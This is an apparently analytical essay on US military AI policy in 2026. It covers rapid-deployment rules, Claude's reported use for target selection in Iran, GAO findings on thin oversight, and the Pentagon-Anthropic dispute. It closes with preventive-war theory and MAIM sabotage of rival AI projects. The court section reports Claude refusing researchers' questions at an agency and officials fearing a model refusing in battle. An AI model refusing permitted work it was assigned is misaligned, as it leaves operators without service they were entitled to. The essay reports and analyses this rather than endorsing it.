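The old system was slow. In a speech at SpaceX, Hegseth complained of staffing and committee cycles that took months or years (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). If the military had needed two years to approve a model, it would have spent 2026 using one from 2024. Even critics of his strategy accept that the old system was slow. In the War on the Rocks article *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), Kane and Chaudhry write that the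 barriers the Pentagon removed were long overdue for removal.

Fear of rivals is also common beyond Hegseth's office. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates federal agencies for Congress. Its 14 October review of military AI, *Artificial Intelligence*, warns that adversaries are investing heavily in AI in ways that threaten peace and stability. An army that takes hours to find a missile launcher will lose people to an enemy that takes minutes. Kane and Chaudhry, however, think a military gains more by using a technology more widely than its rivals than by fielding the most advanced version first. If they are right, training a million people to use last year's model well could be worth more than giving a few offices this month's model.

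Another argument is that soldiers discover what a system is good for by using it. The memo calls for giving operators AI and collecting their comments within days. This works well where mistakes are small and easy to reverse, as in office work. Fortune (2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, had AI draft a report to Congress that would otherwise have taken 200 staff hours. Congress required about 1,400 such reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. If each took 200 hours, they would occupy about 135 people full time, so the saving is welcome but small for an organisation of three million. Learning from mistakes is much harder in combat, where an error may kill the people who could have reported it.

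Delaying a useful tool can also lead to deaths. Suppose a tool that warns of incoming drones would save 10 lives a month, and testing it takes three months. The delay would then lead to 30 deaths. If the tool has a 5% chance of a hidden fault that would kill 1,000 people, and tests would catch half of such faults, testing saves 25 lives on average, so the force should skip it. If the fault would kill 2,000, testing saves 50 lives on average, so the force should test first. Giving every unit the same model at once makes the higher death toll more likely, because one fault can then appear everywhere.

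Finally, visible strength can deter an attack, which is a good reason to demonstrate some systems. It is a weaker reason to rush them, because a failure would also be visible, and an adversary could try to exploit any flaw it found in a widely used model.

### Choosing targets in Iran

The Iran campaign of 2026, Operation Epic Fury, is the main evidence of what the policy can achieve in combat. US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's software platform Maven Smart System. Maven began in 2017 as a project to identify objects in images and video. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Central Command used Claude to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They say the tempo of operations was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, and they cite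 the book *Project Maven* for a later rate of 5,000 targets in a single day.

These numbers measure speed and volume, not how many targets were correct, how many civilians died, or how the same staff would have performed without Claude. The comparison with 2003 is also rough, because the US military gained better sensors, weapons and communications in the 23 years between the two wars.

Speed on this scale creates a lot of work for whoever approves the targets. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. If an officer spent ten minutes on each, checking a thousand would take about 21 eight-hour shifts, and checking 5,000 would take more than 100. A command could find that many people, but if it didn't, officers would spend less time on each check, and a promise that a human approves every strike would mean less.

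Suppose 2% of the proposed targets are wrong and reviewers catch half of those. A list of 1,000 targets leads to 10 mistaken strikes, and a list of 5,000 leads to 50. If the military would have attacked all 5,000 anyway, AI only makes the mistakes happen sooner. But if commanders attack more targets because AI makes them easier to find, the total number of mistakes rises unless targeting also becomes more accurate.

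A mistaken strike could result from an old map, a model that misread an image, or an officer who ignored a warning, so the strike alone doesn't prove that AI was at fault. To identify the cause, investigators would need records of what data the system had, what it recommended and how long anyone looked at the recommendation. Without those records, critics can blame Claude for errors it had no part in, and the Pentagon can attribute software faults to human error.

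Kane and Chaudhry worry about automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine. Generative models produce fluent recommendations with exact coordinates, which can make a guess look like a finding. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a test in which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those percentages are a poor guide to errors in Iran, because the test dates from 2025 and a targeting system works from images and databases rather than from memory. But they do show how much a model's reliability varies with the task, so a general evaluation can't replace one for targeting.

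### Missed demonstrations and thin oversight

Hegseth gave the seven pace-setting projects six months, until early July, to demonstrate something to their first users. Kane and Chaudhry reported on 18 August that the Pentagon had missed the deadline and had said nothing publicly about the projects' status. The demonstrations were meant to provide evidence that the new approach worked. By then the Pentagon had been waiving requirements for months without that evidence, though a few weeks' delay is ordinary in an ambitious programme.

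President Trump reinforced the policy on 5 June with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the removal of unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. One of its four pillars is assurance, which means making sure that AI is reliable, controllable and lawful. Kane and Chaudhry complain that the memorandum didn't name an office to do this work or direct money to it, though it required agencies to deploy new models within about a month. They also think hasty testing can backfire, because soldiers who are surprised by a model's failures will stop using it.

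GAO's review covers the offices that are supposed to catch such failures. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, six tenets in 2021 and a plan with 64 tasks in 2022, an approach it calls Responsible AI. Part of the aim from the start was to speed up adoption, since people are quicker to use a system they trust. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) makes the same argument in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), where he equates responsible AI with AI that works.

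By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks were still incomplete. The division in charge of Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February, when the Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the other posts while their office was being reorganised. A council meant to resolve shared problems didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and it still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet.

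GAO also questioned officials in charge of ten AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. KJZZ reports that six had identified risks in using their systems in real operations. Four said their project's requirements didn't match the Responsible AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are only a memo and don't bind anyone.

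GAO's findings are better evidence of weak oversight than of dangerous weapons. Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps towards following the tenets. Identifying a risk can also be a sign of good work. Hegseth's strategy did not cause all of the weakness in oversight, since the council had stopped meeting more than a year before he signed it, but he sped up deployment when there were already too few people responsible for checking it.

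The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October. GAO wants Congress to order the department to carry out some of GAO's earlier recommendations, including one to define who is responsible for what. In September, three Democratic senators wrote that they were increasingly worried about agencies putting rapid adoption ahead of effective governance.

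### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's contract, worth up to $200 million, became the first serious test of Hegseth's rule against company limits. His strategy required "any lawful use" language in every new AI contract within 180 days. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on two uses it considered unsafe, which Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) describes as mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon answered that no private supplier should dictate how it used technology it had bought.

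When talks failed, Hegseth first proposed compelling Anthropic to supply its technology under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Days later he declared the company a supply chain risk, a label previously applied to foreign adversaries. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March Hegseth and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. At about the same time, Central Command was using Claude to choose targets in Iran.

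Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the measures provisionally in March and permanently on 27 August. She ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given it no chance to respond, and had gone beyond what the first law allows. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains that the only technical justification was a four-page memo by Michael, written after two of the three measures were taken. Michael assumed that Anthropic could still access its models after the military had installed them, a claim the government later dropped. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* also quotes Lin as finding it inconsistent that officials kept discussing the use of Anthropic's Mythos model while calling the company a possible saboteur.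 CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* notes that she left the government free to buy from other suppliers.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which heard the challenge under the second law, ruled more favorably for the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation. According to MeriTalk, the court reasoned that the company faced a limited financial loss, whereas a suspension would have judges managing how the military obtained vital AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

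The two rulings differ mainly because they rest on different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the appeals court case covers interference by "any person". The appeals court therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people would die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle, and the court found this fear reasonable. The dissenting judge thought that the "any person" law also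 required malice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals.

The government's fear concerns the "always" half of the always/never problem, the demand that a weapon work whenever the proper authority orders its use. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons concerns the "never" half. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. That is a strong argument about who should decide, but it has no bearing on whether a model is reliable enough to choose and attack targets by itself, and an "any lawful use" clause doesn't make a model reliable enough to do so.

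The Pentagon's position in court is also hard to reconcile with its strategy. At a hearing in May, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, one judge worried that Claude was unpredictable and another called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions fit every advanced model, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's was no riskier than the others. Hegseth had told commanders to tolerate imperfect alignment for the sake of speed, but the Pentagon was willing to give up some of the best models available when the imperfection was a refusal. On 1 May it increased the number of companies cleared to put frontier AI on its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry point out that it didn't make a matching increase in its capacity to test the companies' models.

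Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under the second law remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government could use the same reasoning against any American supplier whose restrictions interfere with its operations. Other AI companies now have a reason to hesitate before setting their own limits.

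### What is known about China's armed forces

Much of the Pentagon's case rests on what its rivals, above all China, are doing. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so it has no equivalent of the Iran campaign to study. Most of the public evidence comes from purchases and military writing. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a CSET report, identified 343 AI-related contracts in Chinese military purchasing records from 2020. The uses included analysing intelligence, predicting equipment failures, and helping drones navigate and recognise targets. These are similar to American priorities.

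Chinese experts have also worried about moving too fast. Sam Bresnick, also of CSET, reviewed dozens of their articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). Many of the experts thought their own forces lacked good enough data, networks and testing, and some doubted that commanders could trust AI in battle. Both CSET studies are too old to show how quickly China now fields new models or how carefully it tests them first.

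The 30-day target in Hegseth's strategy starts when an AI company releases a model, so American forces would have to meet the same deadline even if China turned out to be years behind.

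## Pre-emptive and preventive war as models

A country that fears falling behind can also use force against the rival that is overtaking it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the risk of "pre-emptive war" is significant in the period before one state develops superintelligence. By the usual definitions, though, this war would be preventive.

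Pre-emption means striking first in the belief that an attack is imminent. Preventive war means fighting now, with no attack imminent, because a rival seems likely to become too strong later. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) explains that a pre-emptive attacker would rather strike first than second, while a preventive attacker would rather fight sooner than later. Its standard example of pre-emption is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Egypt had moved large forces into Sinai, though historians still argue about whether it was going to attack.

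Suppose a country would lose 100 units if an enemy attacked it and 60 if it attacked first. Attacking first makes sense only if the chance of an enemy attack is above 60%. A general watching enemy crews fuel their bombers may be that sure, but a government worried about what a rival will do in ten years rarely can be. The decision also depends on political consequences. According to RAND, Israel decided not to strike Egypt first in October 1973 because the political harm would have outweighed a considerable military advantage.

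### The Caroline test

The usual legal test of imminence comes from a dispute over the American steamer Caroline. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the ship because it was carrying weapons and fighters for attacks on Canada. The Open University recounts that the United States called this an attack on its territory, while Britain claimed self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied in 1841 that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation". The force also had to be proportionate to the danger. Scholars still disagree about whether the raid met Webster's test. *The Merits of the Case* defends the raid, but quotes a historian who thought it hardly met the test.

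The United Nations Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", which seems to rule out striking first. But *A more secure world* (2004), a report by a panel the UN secretary-general had appointed, held that a threatened state may strike first if an attack is imminent, nothing else would stop it, and the response is proportionate.

A government facing a more distant danger is supposed to go to the Security Council. Most participants in a discussion reported by the Stanley Center agreed that governments have a particular duty to seek international support in such cases. The UN panel wanted the council to ask whether the threat was serious, whether averting it was the real purpose, whether other means had failed, whether the force was the minimum necessary, and whether acting was likely to be worse than doing nothing.

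In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the United States claimed a right to strike terrorists and hostile states before their attacks were imminent. *Hitting First* (2020) notes that some saw this as a reckless break with established doctrine and others as a timely update of self-defence. Supporters could argue that a government that waits for proof of an imminent nuclear attack may wait too long. But every government could then claim the same right, including those that fear the United States. The UN panel declined to widen the right of self-defence, although Washington had hoped it would, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Addresses Global Security Issues*.

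Bombing a rival's data centre because a powerful AI model trained there might later help win a war would be preventive, since training a model isn't an armed attack and that possibility doesn't make one imminent. On the panel's view, the bombing would need the Security Council's approval, which China and the United States can both veto. A country whose power grid was already under attack from a rival's AI agents would have a better claim to self-defence, provided it could show who was responsible.

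### Why a declining power might attack

Goldstein's bargaining model, described earlier, makes war look irrational because fighting destroys things the two sides could have shared. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states sometimes fight anyway. One reason he gave is that they misjudge each other, because they have secrets and reasons to bluff. Another is the commitment problem, in which a rising power cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength.

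Suppose a declining state and a rising one are dividing something worth 1 today and 1 tomorrow. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.7, and the winner would take everything in both periods. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.2, so war today is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2 to the declining state.

If the declining state keeps the peace, it can get at most 1 today. Fearon assumes that the rising state sets tomorrow's terms and offers just enough to avoid a war. If the declining state's chance of winning tomorrow is only 0.1, a war then would be worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 to it, so the rising state can offer it nothing. Peace is therefore worth at most 1, and the declining state attacks today. If its chance tomorrow is 0.6, a war then would be worth 0.4. The rising state has to offer at least that much, so peace can be worth 1.4 and a bargain is possible.

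Even in the first case, both sides could do better without a war. If the declining state took everything today and 0.3 tomorrow, it would have 1.3, and the rising state would have 0.7 instead of the 0.4 it could expect from war. But tomorrow the rising state could keep the 0.3 without fear of an attack, so its promise to hand it over isn't credible, and the declining state attacks today even though neither side has misjudged the other.

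The result depends on the assumptions. Each of the last three rows of the table changes one assumption in the case where the declining state's chance falls to 0.1.

| Assumption | Value of war today | Best that peace can offer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning falls to 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | War |
| Chance of winning falls to 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | Peace possible |
| War costs each side 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Peace possible |
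| The fall has only a 50% chance of happening | 1.2 | 1.25 | Peace possible |
| The declining state sets tomorrow's terms | 1.2 | 1.3 | Peace possible |

Fearon stresses that the declining state in this example fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, rather than an invasion. He points out that Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, but it would have controlled enough oil to make demands. A government might similarly attack a rival's AI project because it expected the rival to become much stronger and dictate terms on trade or territory.

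Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that whether a shift in power leads to war depends on its speed as well as its size. In one version of his model, war destroys a share d of what is at stake, both states care a great deal about the future, and the declining state makes the offers. It attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d) before the next round of bargaining. If war would destroy 20% of the stakes, the threshold is a fall of 25 percentage points. A sudden fall of 60 points would lead to war, but six falls of 10 points each would not, because the declining state could give up a little more each time. If war would destroy half the stakes or more, no shift in power is large enough to cause an attack.

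If AI took ten years to make a country dominant, its rivals could adjust, but if it took only a few months, they might have nothing to gain by waiting to attack. This is a reason to pace deployment that doesn't depend on the risk of accidents.

Pre-emption raises a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose whichever state attacks first wins with probability 0.8, the stakes are worth 1, and war costs each side 0.2. Each state expects 0.6 from attacking first, and no division of the stakes can give both that much. If the first attacker wins with probability 0.6 instead, each expects 0.4 from attacking first, and any division that gives each side more than 0.4 can last.

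Powell treats a missed chance to strike first as another shift in power, since it gives the enemy the advantage. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. European leaders believed strongly in striking first in July 1914, but he doesn't find even them arguing that one side would always want to attack. He thinks preventive motives are more common, and cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

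### The Soviet Union and Cuba

Until 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and some people wanted to use that advantage before it disappeared. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later led protests against nuclear weapons, suggested in the late 1940s that the West threaten war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy. He thought Soviet leaders would probably give in, but was prepared to fight if they didn't. John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory, expected a war anyway and favoured attacking early. Life magazine's 1957 obituary quoted him as saying that if people wanted to bomb the Soviets tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

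The American government rejected preventive war. NSC-68, a secret policy paper from 1950, warned that an atomic attack probably wouldn't make the Soviet Union surrender, and that its army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia.

The United States kept its nuclear advantage long after its monopoly ended. The American Prospect (1994) describes a 1961 intelligence estimate that found only four Soviet intercontinental missiles, all on low alert at one test site. An American official put the US total that autumn at 185 such missiles and more than 3,400 deliverable nuclear bombs. Yet John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president the year before on a supposed Soviet lead in missiles. Americans feared a shift in power that hadn't happened. Similarly, some people in Washington now expect China to overtake the United States in AI, although test results show China behind.

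The Soviet Union eventually built an enormous arsenal, but the war von Neumann expected never came. Waiting was dangerous too, as the near misses of the Cold War show, but a preventive war would almost certainly have killed millions of people to avert an attack that did not happen.

In October 1962, American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, from which missiles could reach much of the United States within minutes. Several of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the sites before the missiles were ready. RAND includes the crisis among its cases of preventive attack. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to reconsider. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

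During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy's advisers did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons they could have used against an invasion. A Temple University list of documents includes a letter in which Fidel Castro urged Khrushchev to attack the United States if it invaded Cuba. An American attack meant to remove a future danger could therefore have started a nuclear war immediately. Rendall and colleagues use the crisis as evidence that a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage through AI. They are right that Kennedy took such a risk, but he also chose not to order a preventive attack.

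### China's first bomb

Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme. The National Security Archive (2001) reports that he and his top advisers weighed bombing it or sending covert paramilitary forces, and that American officials discussed military action with senior Taiwanese officials. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) cites a diary entry about a June 1963 White House meeting. The entry mentions an "accidental drop" on the Chinese sites, a phrase the government left out when it published the record.

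U.S. officials continued to consider a strike on China's nuclear program after Kennedy's death. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, President Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff studied plans that included nuclear weapons, and officials asked whether the Soviet Union would help, but it wasn't interested.

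American analysts disagreed widely about how a nuclear-armed China would behave. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) collects many of their reports. One Pentagon office warned that by 1980 a serious conflict with China could kill 100 million Americans. RAND and the State Department's intelligence bureau expected Beijing to stay cautious because it would be weak and fear retaliation.

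An April 1964 State Department study helped persuade the United States not to attack China's nuclear program. It argued that a Chinese bomb wouldn't matter enough to justify great political harm or military risk, that an attack could miss important sites, and that China would keep trying to build a bomb. According to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), the study expected the same kinds of problems from China as before, such as small border wars and support for revolutionaries, and recommended relying on American nuclear deterrence.

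China tested its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium because they had found a reactor at Baotou, but the bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. The analysts knew about the plant but didn't believe it had been running long enough to supply a bomb. If the United States had bombed only the reactor, it would have started a conflict with China without stopping the test.

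The cautious forecasts were more accurate than the Pentagon's. China kept a fairly small arsenal for decades and never used it. But it fought border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969. Afterward, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites.

### Osirak, Iraq and Iran

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad that France had sold to Iraq. Israel feared that Saddam Hussein would use it to make plutonium for bombs. The Security Council condemned the raid unanimously.

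People who defend the raid point out that Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making bombs, and that the attack led Saddam to start a much more determined secret programme based on enriched uranium. If she is right, the raid led to a programme that was much harder to detect than the reactor it destroyed. The 1991 Gulf War interrupted that programme, and inspectors then dismantled what they found.

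In 2003 the United States feared that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and might arm terrorists. The Security Council couldn't agree to authorise force, and the United States and its allies invaded anyway. The Bush administration called its doctrine pre-emption, but RAND classifies the invasion as preventive. Investigators found no stockpiles of weapons and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The war and the violence that followed killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

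Powell's work suggests a better argument for the invasion. He shows that a state may prefer to fight if deterring a rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat, and by 2003 the United States had spent 12 years containing Saddam. But this argument requires a realistic estimate of the war's cost, and the administration's was far too low.

The invasion of Iraq had mixed effects on other countries. Libya gave up its secret nuclear programme in December 2003, perhaps partly out of fear, although it had been negotiating for some time. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as the invasion approached and tested a bomb in 2006.

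Israel called its June 2025 attack on Iran pre-emptive. Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for roughly ten bombs if it enriched the material further, but American intelligence had judged in March that Iran wasn't building a weapon. The attack was therefore preventive, because the danger lay in what Iran might later be able to do. The United States joined the attack and bombed nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. President Trump said the bombs had obliterated the sites, but an early American intelligence report estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only months. The Pentagon later suggested a delay of up to two years, and international inspectors lost track of the uranium.

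The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in late February 2026, about eight months later. Central Command used Claude to choose targets in the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury. Iran fired missiles at Israel and American bases in the region, and disrupted shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. The scale of the bombing doesn't show how much uranium or expertise survived, and the second war makes it hard to claim that the first had solved the problem.

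These cases are too few and too different to give a success rate. But the United States and Israel attacked Iraq and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, while the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or Cuba, where an attack might have started a nuclear war. The exception is China, which the United States decided not to strike before its first nuclear test, even though China couldn't yet retaliate with nuclear weapons.

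### The one percent doctrine

In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind describes how Vice President Dick Cheney reacted in November 2001 to reports that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met al-Qaeda's leaders. Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to treat it as a certainty in deciding how to respond.

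The doctrine resembles the strong form of the precautionary principle, because it calls for action against a terrible harm that nobody has shown to be likely. It also shifts the burden of proof, as a caution-first policy does. Before the 2003 invasion, the United States demanded that Iraq show it had no banned weapons, which is very hard to prove to a government that distrusts the evidence.

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 and has a 1% chance of happening. The expected loss is 10, so a response that costs 50 isn't worthwhile even if it is sure to work. Under Cheney's rule, the government compares 50 with 1,000 and goes ahead. If it faced 100 independent threats like this, it would spend 5,000 to prevent an average of one disaster.

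A defender of the doctrine could answer that some losses are far greater than 1,000. That is a good argument for acting on small probabilities, particularly if the danger is human extinction, but people can act on a 1% chance without treating it as a certainty. If the response does little harm, such as questioning the scientists, a 1% chance may be enough to justify it. If the response is a war, the government has to count the war's own risks. An attack on a nuclear power might have a 1% chance of escalating into nuclear war, and under the doctrine the government would have to treat that as a certainty too. The doctrine would then rule out both attacking and holding back, which is Sunstein's objection to strong precaution.

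Caution about a danger therefore doesn't imply restraint in action. In a 2023 article for Time, for example, Yudkowsky called for an international halt to large AI training runs and said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He favoured force because he was so worried about AI, and a less worried government would have less reason to attack.

The argument from irreversible harm supports holding back one's own AI system much better than it supports bombing someone else's, even though fear of the same accident may motivate both. A developer that waits can change its mind a month later, but a government that bombs can't bring back the people it killed or choose how its rival responds.

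### What the analogy needs to hold for AI

Preventive force against an AI project would make sense only if the attacker could see the project approaching a dangerous threshold, knew that crossing it would shift the balance of power, could destroy the project, and could tolerate the retaliation.

A government can photograph a missile site or detect a nuclear test, but an AI model can become far more capable without any visible change to its data centre. Satellites can show that a data centre is growing, but not whether it is running a shopping assistant or training a system that improves itself. Even developers, who can test their models directly, find it hard to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra. A foreign intelligence agency would probably be much less certain, and might notice a danger too late or see one that didn't exist.

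The shift in power is also uncertain. According to Patell and Guest, America's adversaries might doubt that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use it to threaten their survival. A rival that gave each of these an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would put the chance of all three at about 51%. That is below the threshold in the two-period example above, where the declining state should attack only if the chance that it will lose its bargaining power is above 60%. This uncertainty gives some protection against war, but it could disappear quickly if one country's AI visibly began to improve itself.

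Rivals may also misread who is gaining power. Patell and Guest mention that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power. Chinese leaders could therefore mistake an American company's training run for a government weapons programme, even if the Pentagon had nothing to do with it.

Data centres are large and easy to find, so an attacker could destroy many of them. The model is harder to destroy, because its developer can keep copies elsewhere and the researchers would still know how to build another. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a country could eliminate a rival's AI programme. At best it might gain some time, as Israel perhaps did by bombing Iraq's nuclear reactor in 1981, and the rival might then rebuild in secret, as Iraq did. The delay would be valuable only if the attacker used it, for example to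 negotiate an agreement or make its own systems safer.

Tolerable retaliation is the hardest condition to meet, because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. In the two-period example, war stops being worthwhile once the damage to the declining state exceeds 0.4, even if that state expects to have no power tomorrow. A nuclear exchange would do far more damage than that, so a government would have to be confident that its rival wouldn't respond with nuclear weapons. It might be confident of this if the attack was small or hard to trace.

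## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would let a rival gain sole possession of superintelligence. Any state that tried should expect others to sabotage its project before it finished, and if every government knows this, none should try. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a government would start with attacks that are small or hard to trace. Dan Hendrycks directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

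The three authors believe MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' position, but they also want governments to work at maintaining it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that this mixes a forecast with a recommendation. The distinction matters because governments might sabotage each other's projects even if threatening to do so is bad policy.

### What would set it off

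A state's bid for dominance through AI would trigger sabotage because other states would have two reasons to fear it. The state could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and impose its will on its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A developer whose AI did world-class research at 100 times human speed could run 10,000 copies of it. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year.

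Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any country would get far enough ahead to dominate, since the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered this and other criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They argue that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage. At ten times the usual speed, a country that began seven months before its rival would make nearly six years of ordinary progress before the rival started.

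The responses escalate in severity. A government would begin by spying on the project. If what it found was alarming, it could secretly sabotage training, and then openly attack the project's computers. More severe responses are physical strikes on data centres or their power plants and, at the extreme, threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

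An escalation ladder like this could lead to war by mistake, so the paper proposes several ways to keep the standoff stable. Governments would tell each other in advance which activities would bring which response. They would keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, and build large data centres far from cities. They would accept inspections, so that nobody attacked a data centre that only ran consumer services. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a site had broken the rules. Governments would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. The standoff is meant to last only until states can find a safer way to continue.

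### Preventing instead of retaliating

The name is a deliberate reference to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. But the two threats work differently.

| | Nuclear retaliation | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What brings the response | A nuclear attack | A project that could give a rival dominance |
| Purpose of the response | To punish the attacker | To stop or delay the project |
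| What the target loses | Possibly its whole society | The project, unless the conflict widens |
| What the responder must know | Who attacked | What the project is and how close it is to success |
| If a state carries out the threat | Deterrence has failed | The response can still succeed |

Hendrycks and Khoja call this pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. It is preventive by the definitions in the previous section, because the danger is what the rival might do once it finishes its AI.

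Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that made nuclear deterrence work. The forbidden act was clear, everyone could see it coming, and everyone would know who had done it. Weapons would survive a first strike and almost certainly get through. They didn't launch automatically, and both sides understood all this. The two critics think AI lacks four of these conditions (a clear line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding) and doubt it has the other three.

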